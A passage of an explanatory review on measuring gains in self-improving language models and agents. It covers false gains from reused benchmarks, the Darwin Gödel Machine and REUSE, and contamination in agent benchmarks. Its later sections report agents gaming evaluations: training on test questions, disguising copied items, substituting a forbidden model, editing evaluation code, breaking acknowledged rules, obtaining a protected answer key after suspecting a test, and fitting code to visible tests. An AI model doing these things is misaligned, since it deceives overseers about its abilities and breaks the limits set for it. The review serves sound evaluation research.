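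The teacher's answers raised accuracy on all kinds of problem, so the gains on rarely solved problems might just reflect a larger overall improvement. In a regression that allowed for this, the teacher's answers still raised the odds of success on rarely solved problems about 6.8 times as much as training with the answer key did. But self-training with the answer key also produced some extra gain on those problems, so it did not improve everything in proportion.

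The ten problems that the untrained model never solved are the only direct evidence on whether training expanded the model's abilities, and they are inconclusive. Five improved in at least one run with the teacher and two in at least one run with self-training, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.35). Xu and colleagues also write that no self-training run solved any of these ten more than once in 128 tries. That conflicts with their own results, which count two of the problems as improved with self-training, because a problem must be solved at least twice to count as improved.

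Contamination could matter here too. AIME 2026 took place after Qwen3-8B's training data ended, so its problems cannot have leaked into that data. On the ten AIME 2026 problems that were rarely or never solved, the teacher led six to two, which is also not significant (*p* = 0.17).

### Problems lost in training

The untrained model reliably solved only eight AIME problems, too few to show what abilities it lost in training. Xu and colleagues therefore collected 1,163 MATH problems that the model solved about half the time. A problem normally counted as solved once the success rate reached 59% and as unsolved once it fell below 41%. Between those rates, it kept its previous status.

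Training with the answer key raised average accuracy on these problems from 55.0% to 60.6%. It moved 149 problems from unsolved to solved and 106 from solved to unsolved. For majority-vote training, those counts were 145 and 88. For the frozen model, evaluated the same number of times, they were typically 10 and 8, due to chance.

Many of the losses were large. Across 20 comparisons, the frozen model's success rate on any one problem never moved by more than 23.4 points. In the trained versions, 58 of the 106 losses in one and 60 of the 88 in the other exceeded that. The share of problems lost does not apply to ordinary tests, because this set consists of problems near the dividing line. Qwen3-8B had also probably seen many of these problems in pretraining, so some losses may come from training disturbing memorised answers.

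Majority-vote training was less predictable than these totals suggest. On a subset of 175 problems, one run lost about half as many problems as it gained, while the other two lost more than they gained. The answer-key version gained more than it lost in all three of its runs.

The version trained on the teacher's answers seemed to lose the most problems, 177, but Xu and colleagues excluded its losses because the length limit cut off as many as 65.3% of its answers, up from 16.5%. Among the answers it finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. That increase may overstate its improvement, because harder problems tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to be cut off.

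The reinforcement learning version failed outright on AIME in all three runs, repeating itself until it reached the length limit. In one run, the accuracy of the majority vote on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while the share of test answers that were cut off rose from 47% to 96%. A developer tracking only the majority vote's accuracy would have thought the training was going well.

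### How far the result reaches

Xu and colleagues tested one model family, with small adapters, for three rounds and about 270 updates. ProRL's training was far longer, so Xu and colleagues' result does not settle whether prolonged reinforcement learning expands ability. Their training problems were also much easier than AIME, and a model that practises only problems it can mostly solve has little chance of learning to solve harder ones. Methods that generate harder problems as the model improves might do better.

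*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested several kinds of self-training, including one that moves from easier to harder problems, on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. All of them improved on the base model and then levelled off, usually below the level reached by training with correct answers. The best result, from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that criticised and revised its own answers, came close to that level.

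### Controls that need no new experiments

A study that compares several training methods usually evaluates the untrained model once for each of them. If it samples new answers each time, it already has several frozen controls. From its existing records, Xu, Yan and colleagues show, such a study can:

- compare the untrained evaluations with each other, to see how large a gain or loss each measure reports when nothing has changed;
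- pool them into one baseline and test each problem against it, leaving out one evaluation at a time to check for false detections;
- give the frozen control as many evaluation stages as the trained models, which raised the typical number of false losses from 5 to 8;
- compare the size of each loss with the largest change in the frozen model;
- check at every stage how many answers hit the length limit;
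- score all training runs on the same problems.

The estimated false expansion rate under the two-success rule is less reliable with fewer untrained evaluations. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 5.8% with all eleven, but with only four, the estimate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they chose. They needed nine to stay within two percentage points of 5.8%.

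## Agents that rewrite their own code and are selected on a reused benchmark

A loop that rewrites an agent's code may score a hundred versions on the same few dozen tasks. Choosing among that many scores can produce a false gain even if no test question has leaked. If the loop leaves the model's weights unchanged, it cannot put test questions into them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a modern AI agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores instead. It begins with a single coding agent, made up of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each iteration has five steps:

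1. The system chooses a parent from its archive of agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. Promising agents go on to larger sets, of up to 200 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 50 on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.
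5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The archive lets the search recover from a bad step. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified descends from two agents that scored below their parents. SICA, a similar self-editing agent, pursues higher scores more directly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by their descendants' pooled results. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this measure as "clade-level metaproductivity".

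*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that 80 iterations over about two weeks raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to replace a single passage instead of the whole text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. The extra attempts use more computation per task, which may account for part of the gain.

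The Polyglot scores come from the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If each agent did as well on the 50 tasks in the full run as it had during the search, the score on the other 175, which played no part in the selection, doubled from 14.3% to 28.6%. That is a gain of about 14 points, compared with 24 on the 50 tasks.

The researchers also tested the evolved agents with other models and on other tasks. The table gives the results in percent.

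| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench Verified | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

Changing the model shows that the new code does not depend on one model's quirks, but not that it helps on other kinds of task. The transfer from SWE-bench Verified to Polyglot is better evidence, because the agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Testing on Polyglot also avoids counting answers remembered from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have leaked into training data. The gain from transfer in the opposite direction, from Polyglot to SWE-bench Verified, is only 4.5 points, about one standard error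 if both agents attempted 200 tasks.

### How luck alone raises a score

The first section described a loop that tries 99 useless changes and accepts any version that beats the current score. If the errors in the scores are independent, the loop's false gain can be calculated in two steps.

Including the starting agent's, there are 100 scores. Any of the first *i* scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the *i*th version sets a new record with probability 1/*i*. The expected number of accepted changes is

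1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final score is the highest of 100 draws. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value. On a test of 200 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points

The reported score therefore rises by about 9 points, although no version is better than the first.

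Chen and colleagues point out that this false gain depends on how many candidates the loop scores, not on how many rounds it runs. The gain grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. With 1,000 useless changes, the loop accepts 6.5 on average, and its benchmark score rises by about 3.2 standard errors. Using four times as many tasks halves the false gain.

The same calculation gives a rough check on the Darwin Gödel Machine. For an agent that solves 14% of 50 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the best score among 81 equally good agents would be about 12 points too high. Luck could therefore explain the whole ten-point difference between the gains on the 50 selected Polyglot tasks and on the other 175, but not the 14-point gain on those 175.

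Unlike in this model, the versions in a real loop usually make correlated errors, because a new version shares most of its code with its parent and tends to solve the same tasks. Suppose every version always solves 80 of the 200 tasks, always fails another 80, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. The average score is still 50%, but results on only 40 tasks vary by chance, so the expected false gain falls from 9 points to 4. If all versions made exactly the same errors, the loop would accept no new versions.

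Many changes make an agent worse, which leaves fewer candidates that could be selected by luck. Some loops also accept a change only if it improves the score by a minimum margin. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not require a higher score to keep an agent. Luck still affects its results because high scorers become parents more often and the developers report the best agent in the archive.

The effect appears when candidates are tested again. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of its best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without selection, that should happen in about half of cases.

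### When proposals depend on earlier scores

In practice, the proposer sees how earlier versions did and adapts the next one to the same tasks, which the model above also leaves out. This adaptation can inflate a score far more than picking the luckiest of many independent attempts.

Suppose a test consists of 200 yes-or-no questions, and a proposer that knows nothing about them submits 99 sets of random answers. After each set, it learns only whether the score was above or below 50%. It then reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets and takes a majority vote across all 99. The sets now average about 53% correct, and the majority vote scores about 71%. Picking the best single set would have given about 59%. On new questions, the same method would score 50%.

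Each parent agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reads the logs of its benchmark attempts before it proposes a feature, so the feature may suit those tasks better than others, though the agent is unlikely to have intended this.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls a change a false promotion if the loop keeps it even though true performance did not improve. The paper identifies three causes: choosing the best of several candidates in a round, testing in many rounds, and letting earlier results shape later candidates. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of tests but not for the influence of earlier results, because they assume that the evaluation data played no part in producing the candidates.

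### An error budget for every possible history

Sun and colleagues propose a rule, REUSE, that lets a loop use one evaluation set throughout and still limits the risk of false promotions:

1. The proposer may use any development data it likes. From the evaluation set, it learns only which candidate the loop promoted in each round, if any. It sees no scores and no individual results.
2. For each candidate, the rule counts the tasks that only the candidate solves and the tasks that only the current system solves. It ignores tasks on which they agree.
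3. The rule calculates how likely the candidate would be to win at least this many of the disagreements if each were a coin toss.
4. A candidate passes if this probability is below a threshold. If several pass, the loop promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

Restricting feedback is not enough, as the yes-or-no example shows, since the proposer there also learned very little after each attempt. REUSE therefore sets the threshold by counting every history of decisions the proposer could have seen. Suppose the loop is in round *t* and has made *p* promotions, with *K* candidates in each round. The promotions could have come in C(*t* − 1, *p*) different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates, so there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^*p* possible histories.

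For each possible history, the next candidates are fixed without any further use of the evaluation set, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE divides the permitted error among all these tests. Each candidate gets the budget

*δ* = *α* · *w* · *v* / (C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^(*p* + 1))

where *w* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *v* = 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)). Here *α* is the permitted chance of making any false promotion in the whole run. The extra factor *K* covers the candidates in the current round. The weights *w* and *v* spread *α* over rounds and numbers of promotions, so that all the budgets together never exceed it.

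Take *α* = 0.05, round 10, two earlier promotions and eight candidates per round. Then C(9, 2) = 36 and 8³ = 512, and the budget is

*δ* = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

Part of this budget goes to the test and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If the split is even, a candidate would have to win 11 disagreements without losing any in round 1, and 30 in round 10.

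This makes the rule hard to use on small benchmarks. If a change affected only 20 results on a 200-task test, it could not pass in round 10 even if all 20 were improvements. The guarantee also requires an evaluation set that did not influence the starting system, which excludes any benchmark that has leaked into the model's training data.

### False promotions in practice

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a program that learns to make these predictions. They ran each rule 30 times, with 200 rounds per run. The loop scored candidates on 2,000 examples, and the researchers measured true performance on 50,000 others.

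The table compares ways of deciding what to keep. The last column shows by how much the reused examples overstated the final improvement.

| Rule | True gain (points) | Promotions per run | Share false | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in each round | 7.04 | 13.0 | 19% | 0.43 |
| Search with a population of top scorers ("Elite") | 6.72 | 14.3 | 21% | 0.47 |
| Search in the style of SICA | 6.36 | 12.3 | 20% | 0.34 |
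| Search in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 6.4 | 18% | 0.06 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 2% | 0.31 |
| Split the 5% evenly over all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0% | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0% | 0.05 |

REUSE made no false promotions and reached almost the same true performance as the simple rule of keeping the best candidate. With 10,000 evaluation examples, both gained 7.19 points, but the simple rule still made 71 false promotions in 30 runs.

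REUSE thus did not produce better systems than the simple rule, but it gave a more reliable record of which changes had helped. The false promotions did little damage, probably because most of the changes had very small effects. Sun and colleagues counted a promotion as false if it did not raise accuracy on the 50,000 examples. That measurement is also somewhat noisy, so they may have counted a few tiny improvements as false.

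The experiment is also only weak evidence that adapting to earlier results was a major problem here, because splitting the 5% evenly over all tests prevented every false promotion too, even though it does not correct for that adaptation. However, the even split accepted too few changes. REUSE probably did better because its budget is largest at the start, when big improvements are easiest to find.

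### Why reuse often does less harm than expected

Studies by Recht, Roelofs and their colleagues, which Sun and colleagues cite, found less overfitting from benchmark reuse than worst-case theory predicts. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether this is because successful machine-learning strategies have short descriptions.

A description of *b* bits can pick out one of at most 2^*b* strategies. If all of these were equally good, luck would raise the best score by no more than about

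√(2*b* · ln 2) standard errors

on average. Choosing among 100 versions takes fewer than seven bits, which gives a limit of about 3 standard errors, compared with the exact value of 2.51. A strategy adapted to hundreds of individual test items needs a much longer description, and the limit then gives little protection.

Bertran and colleagues had an AI agent use a validation set to search for good models. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and an extremely short prompt, and checked whether it could match the first agent's result. In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each model beat the best one so far. The results support the explanation. When they deliberately made the searching agent overfit the validation set, a fresh agent could not reproduce its performance from a short prompt.

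This also explains why the trick with the yes-or-no questions is unusual. Its final answers have no short description, because they depend on 99 random sets. By contrast, "view part of a file instead of all of it" is a short description of a useful change. An auditor could test a self-rewriting agent the same way, by giving a copy of the original agent a one-sentence summary of each change and checking whether the copy makes the same gain.

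### Gains that stay on the selected benchmark

A short description protects against gains that come from luck, but not against changes that really help on one benchmark and nowhere else. Detecting such changes requires tests on other benchmarks.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which bases each rewrite on one failed attempt. Their system can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. They ran both systems on 60 Polyglot tasks with the same model, then tested the resulting agents on two other benchmarks without further changes. The scores are in percent.

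| Agent | Polyglot (used for selection) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2 | 26.7 | 55.0 |

The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42.4 points on Polyglot but only 10.0 and 13.3 on the other benchmarks. The evolved agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, so luck on the 60 tasks is not the main reason for the larger gain.

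Part of the difference may come from difficulty. SWE-bench Pro requires changes to large codebases, and an agent can get better at Polyglot's short exercises without getting much better at such changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's result is more worrying because it gained 27.1 points on Polyglot and almost nothing elsewhere.

The outside tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per test, which would mean the Mendel Gödel Machine solved six more tasks on SWE-bench Pro and eight more on SWE-bench Multilingual. Each gain is less than two standard errors. Liu and colleagues note that they had the budget for only a few independent runs.

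In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in the opposite direction, running the Darwin and Huxley systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and testing the resulting agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. They also ran their own method, ELITE, which doesn't use benchmark results. In each round, ELITE writes seven different changes to the same parent agent, inspects the code, and combines the compatible changes. It checks only that the new agent works. The table gives averages over three full runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

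| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two systems that selected agents by score gained more than 26 points on the tasks used for selection, but at most 1.3 points on either of the other two benchmarks. ELITE gained almost as much on SWE-bench Pro without using its tasks, and gained 5 to 9 points on the other two.

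In another experiment, Ren and colleagues kept ELITE's seven changes per round but used scores on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks to choose one of them. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, while the scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot fell to 70.0% and 62.0%. One would expect this if selection favours changes that suit the benchmark used to select them. But the experiment was a single run, and it also removed the step that combines changes.

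The results were less clear with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The Darwin system gained 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot, while the Huxley system gained 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8.0 on Polyglot. Each figure comes from one run. Ren and colleagues have an interest in showing that their own method transfers better, although five of them also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

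These results conflict with the original tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which evolving on SWE-bench Verified doubled the score on Polyglot. The difference may be partly due to the starting agent. The original one solved only 20% of its tasks and had crude tools, so almost any sensible improvement would have helped on other benchmarks too. Ren and colleagues started with an agent that solved 60%, which had fewer general faults left to fix. But ELITE found some of those faults from the same starting point, so the lack of transfer was not inevitable.

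Chen and colleagues describe experiments with RRSI, a method for evolving harnesses. The version without safeguards against overfitting scored highest on the development tasks, at 92.8, but its average on outside tests was 40.3, within a point of the original harness's average.

In ECG-RSI, a loop that modifies a data pipeline, the error rate on the development data fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. The average gain on seven outside benchmarks was 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when scores on three of the benchmarks fell. The total gain on these benchmarks was substantial, but about four fifths of it came in the first round, which a developer who compared only the starting and final scores would miss.

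Many studies do not report the comparison. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 54, or 60%, tested the result on tasks that had not been used for any selection. The true share may be lower. An AI assistant did much of the survey's classification, and when people checked a random sample that included 22 of these studies, the share among those 22 was 45%.

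### Gains that carried over

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that did much better on outside tests. The system, AIDE², improves a research agent that optimises code. The agent works on tasks from machine learning, algorithm design and AI agent engineering, and sees a public score for each attempt. A second agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite if it gets a better average grade on private data that the research agent never sees. Every version has the same budget for each task.

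In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The number accepted is weak evidence that the rewrites helped, because a loop trying 99 useless changes would accept 4.2 on average, and seven or more about one time in nine. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The outside benchmarks are more informative. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of machine-learning research projects. On WeatherBench 2, the agent had to improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of task not used in the selection. Higher is better in every column, and the ± figures are standard errors.

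| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Agent developed by people | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

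The gains on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench each exceed three standard errors. The result on WeatherBench 2 is less certain because it rests on three runs of a single task. The step-85 agent also matched or beat an agent that Weco AI, the company behind the project, had developed over two years. Between steps 47 and 85, the system accepted two more rewrites, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved.

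The selection method probably helped. The tasks came from three fields, which makes it harder for a narrow trick to raise the average. The private data also filtered out changes that looked good only on the public score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had beaten the current agent on that score, so a loop that relied on it might have accepted them.

This was still adaptive reuse, because the agent that wrote the rewrites saw the private grades of earlier versions. One accepted change may also have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher, because it repaired a scoring script that had failed a whole task whenever one test case crashed. The final agent also had a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed its runs on the outside benchmarks, the rule never changed which solution the agent chose.

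Other changes could plausibly help in general. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into each prompt, while the final agent used a short summary. By the end of a run, the summary made prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Where cost limited the run, shorter prompts left money for more attempts.

The gains also held with other models, but to different degrees. With Gemini 3 Flash and a larger budget, the final agent scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, more than the starting agent scored with the much stronger Claude Fable 5 (1796). With Fable 5, the new code made no clear difference to the MLE-Bench score.

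## Agents that find the answers or train on them

Most of the leaks described so far were accidents. An agent with web access, a training budget and instructions to raise a score can add the test to the training data, either by mistake or because that is the quickest way to reach the goal. Checking the training data beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the agent collects the data during the run.

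### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can post-train a model, which means turning a base model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Each agent gets a base model, one target benchmark, one H100 chip, unrestricted internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code or training data, but it can run the evaluation script any number of times. A full set of 28 runs pairs each of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with each of seven benchmarks. Most of the leading agents did three sets. The rules forbid training on test data, changing the evaluation script, and fine-tuning any model except the one supplied.

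In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma 3 4B for HumanEval and wrote a filter to discard training examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the benchmark. Its first training attempt, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time, so it cut the data to 20,000 and later used 30,000. After nine hours and 20 minutes, Gemma solved 37.3% of 150 problems, up from none of 20 at the start. The filter would have missed reworded problems, but it was clearly an attempt to follow the rules.

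The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The table gives average scores in percent. Its third column shows the untrained models' scores with a few examples in the prompt and no chat template. BFCL tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
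|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Main | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (easy questions) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

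1 / (official score − untrained score)

so a gain in the weighted average reflects the average share of the gap that the agent closed. For Opus 4.6 this is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%.

Much of that is probably due to formatting. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, which is about what the models trained by Opus 4.6 scored. The untrained models scored far lower because they often failed to answer in the required form. Opus 4.6's whole lead over the untrained models that were given examples comes from BFCL. Without BFCL's contribution, Opus 4.6's weighted total would be 17.5 points and theirs would be 18.0, although penalties for breaking the rules also lowered Opus 4.6's score. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

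Agents scored higher than the official versions in three cases. On BFCL, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version, and an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84%. On GPQA, an agent brought Gemma to 33%, against 31%, but that difference is too small to be conclusive on 448 questions. The official versions also have to do many other things well, while the agents trained each model for one test.

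Scores have since risen. The changelog on the *PostTrainBench* website put Claude Opus 4.7 in first place on April 24, 2026. The model card *GLM 5.2 FP8*, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports 34.3% for GLM-5.2 and 37.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* nevertheless describes GLM-5.2 as the leader on this benchmark.

### How agents broke the rules

Rank and colleagues had another agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run to find violations. It gave separate verdicts on the use of test data and of forbidden models. Under its instructions, agents could look at test questions but not train on any part of them, and unclear overlaps counted as violations. A flagged run received the untrained model's score.

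The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of the agents added later in the study. Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs. Eight of the 12 came from its 12 HumanEval runs, so if no run had more than one flag, the judge flagged two thirds of its HumanEval runs.

The violations took four forms:

- Training on the test file. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code reads "Repeat the data multiple times to overfit to GPQA".
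- Copying test questions into supposedly synthetic data. Kimi K2.5 did this with HumanEval. Opus 4.6 did it with BFCL, and in another case tried to disguise the copies.
- Writing data aimed at particular test items. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples for those weaknesses. Kimi K2.5 took themes and marking criteria from HealthBench's files.
- Using a public dataset that contains test material. Opus 4.6 loaded a programming dataset with problems derived from HumanEval.

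The third form is close to the benchmark-adjacent data that human developers also use, and the rules let agents see the questions and their own results. The fourth may be an honest mistake.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained three of the four base models on BFCL's test questions. The site that hosts BFCL labels these questions "train", and the agent often failed to notice the error. The same kind of mislabeling put GPQA into Soofi S. The 89% result came from this agent on this benchmark. The scoring rule implies that the run passed review, but an independent check of its training data would make the result more convincing.

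The judge also found one substituted model. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B and noted this in a code comment. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, one agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its scores. According to the project's March 2026 changelog, the team repeated runs of five agents because agents had edited the chat template.

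Agents sometimes broke rules they had already acknowledged. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context window.

They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the top scorer, Opus 4.6, had the most flags, but the evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3% but broke the rules on four benchmarks in 28 runs, a rate at least as high as Opus 4.6's 12 flags in 84 runs.

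### Answers met during the test

Even an agent with clean training data can come across the answers during a test. Models need web access to take BrowseComp, which tests how well they find obscure information online. Anthropic explains, in a passage quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), that answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and can turn up in search results.

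Anthropic's March 2026 report *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes this problem. When Opus 4.6 worked as a team of agents on 1,266 problems, 11 of its answers came from benchmark material. Nine came from ordinary leaks, according to the summary *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*. In the other two cases, the model noticed that the question was oddly specific, suspected a test, identified the benchmark, and obtained the protected answer key. One of these two attempts used 40.5 million tokens.

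Anthropic corrected the scores in its system cards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For teams of agents, it blocked the leaked pages and reran the flagged problems. For single agents, it marked the newly flagged answers wrong.

| Model and setup | Newly flagged answers | Correct when rerun | Score before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, team | 11 | 8 | 86.81 → 86.57 |
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | – | 83.97 → 83.73 |
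| Sonnet 4.6, team | 11 | 5 | 82.62 → 82.07 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | – | 74.72 → 74.01 |

The largest correction is 0.71 points, so the leaks that Anthropic found do not explain these models' high scores. Opus 4.6 had a higher rate as a team of agents (0.87%) than as a single agent (0.24%). The summary attributes this to the team's greater token use, which gives it more chances to encounter a leak. But the counts are small, and Sonnet 4.6's rates hardly differ between the two setups.

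Agents may also leave traces that help later agents. According to Anthropic's post, some online shops turn every search query into a permanent public page, even when no product matches. An agent that searches such a site can publish the gist of a test question and its own guesses about the answer.

### Passing the visible tests

A coding agent can usually see some of the tests while it works, so it can fit the code to those tests without building what the user asked for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing the visible tests overstates a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

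Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and the reference solution passes both sets. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

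Every model came close to passing all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three search methods the team tried. Models with lower MMLU scores tended to have larger gaps, and even the strongest models had some gap. Further rounds of search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it grew.

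The gap also grew with task size. For reference solutions under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Zhao and colleagues' headline figure is a rise of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Their detailed analysis gives 27 points for the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, so the figure describes bad cases rather than typical ones. The fit is loose (*R*² = 0.21).

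Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the real goal. In one clear case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But ordinary bugs also create a gap. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of situations, and failures are independent. A test of one feature passes 95% of the time and a test that needs five features passes 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, so the gap is 18 points without any cheating. Larger programs have more features that must work together, so their gaps should be larger for this reason too.

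This also helps reconcile the results with those of PostTrainBench. Weaker models may have larger gaps because they write worse code, in which case the gap is a poor measure of how willing they are to break a rule.

### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Hidden tests are effective against memorised inputs because the agent cannot fit its code to tests it never sees. They help less once the loop uses their scores to choose between versions, as the previous section explained. PostTrainBench would need new tests to hide, because its benchmarks are public and the agents know their names.

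Restricting access prevents some violations. In PostTrainBench, agents had a working API key for the evaluation, and only a written rule prohibited other uses. Running the evaluation on a separate machine would have kept the key from them. Web access is harder to restrict because agents also use it to find legitimate training data. BrowseComp requires web access, and blocking pages prevents only known leaks.

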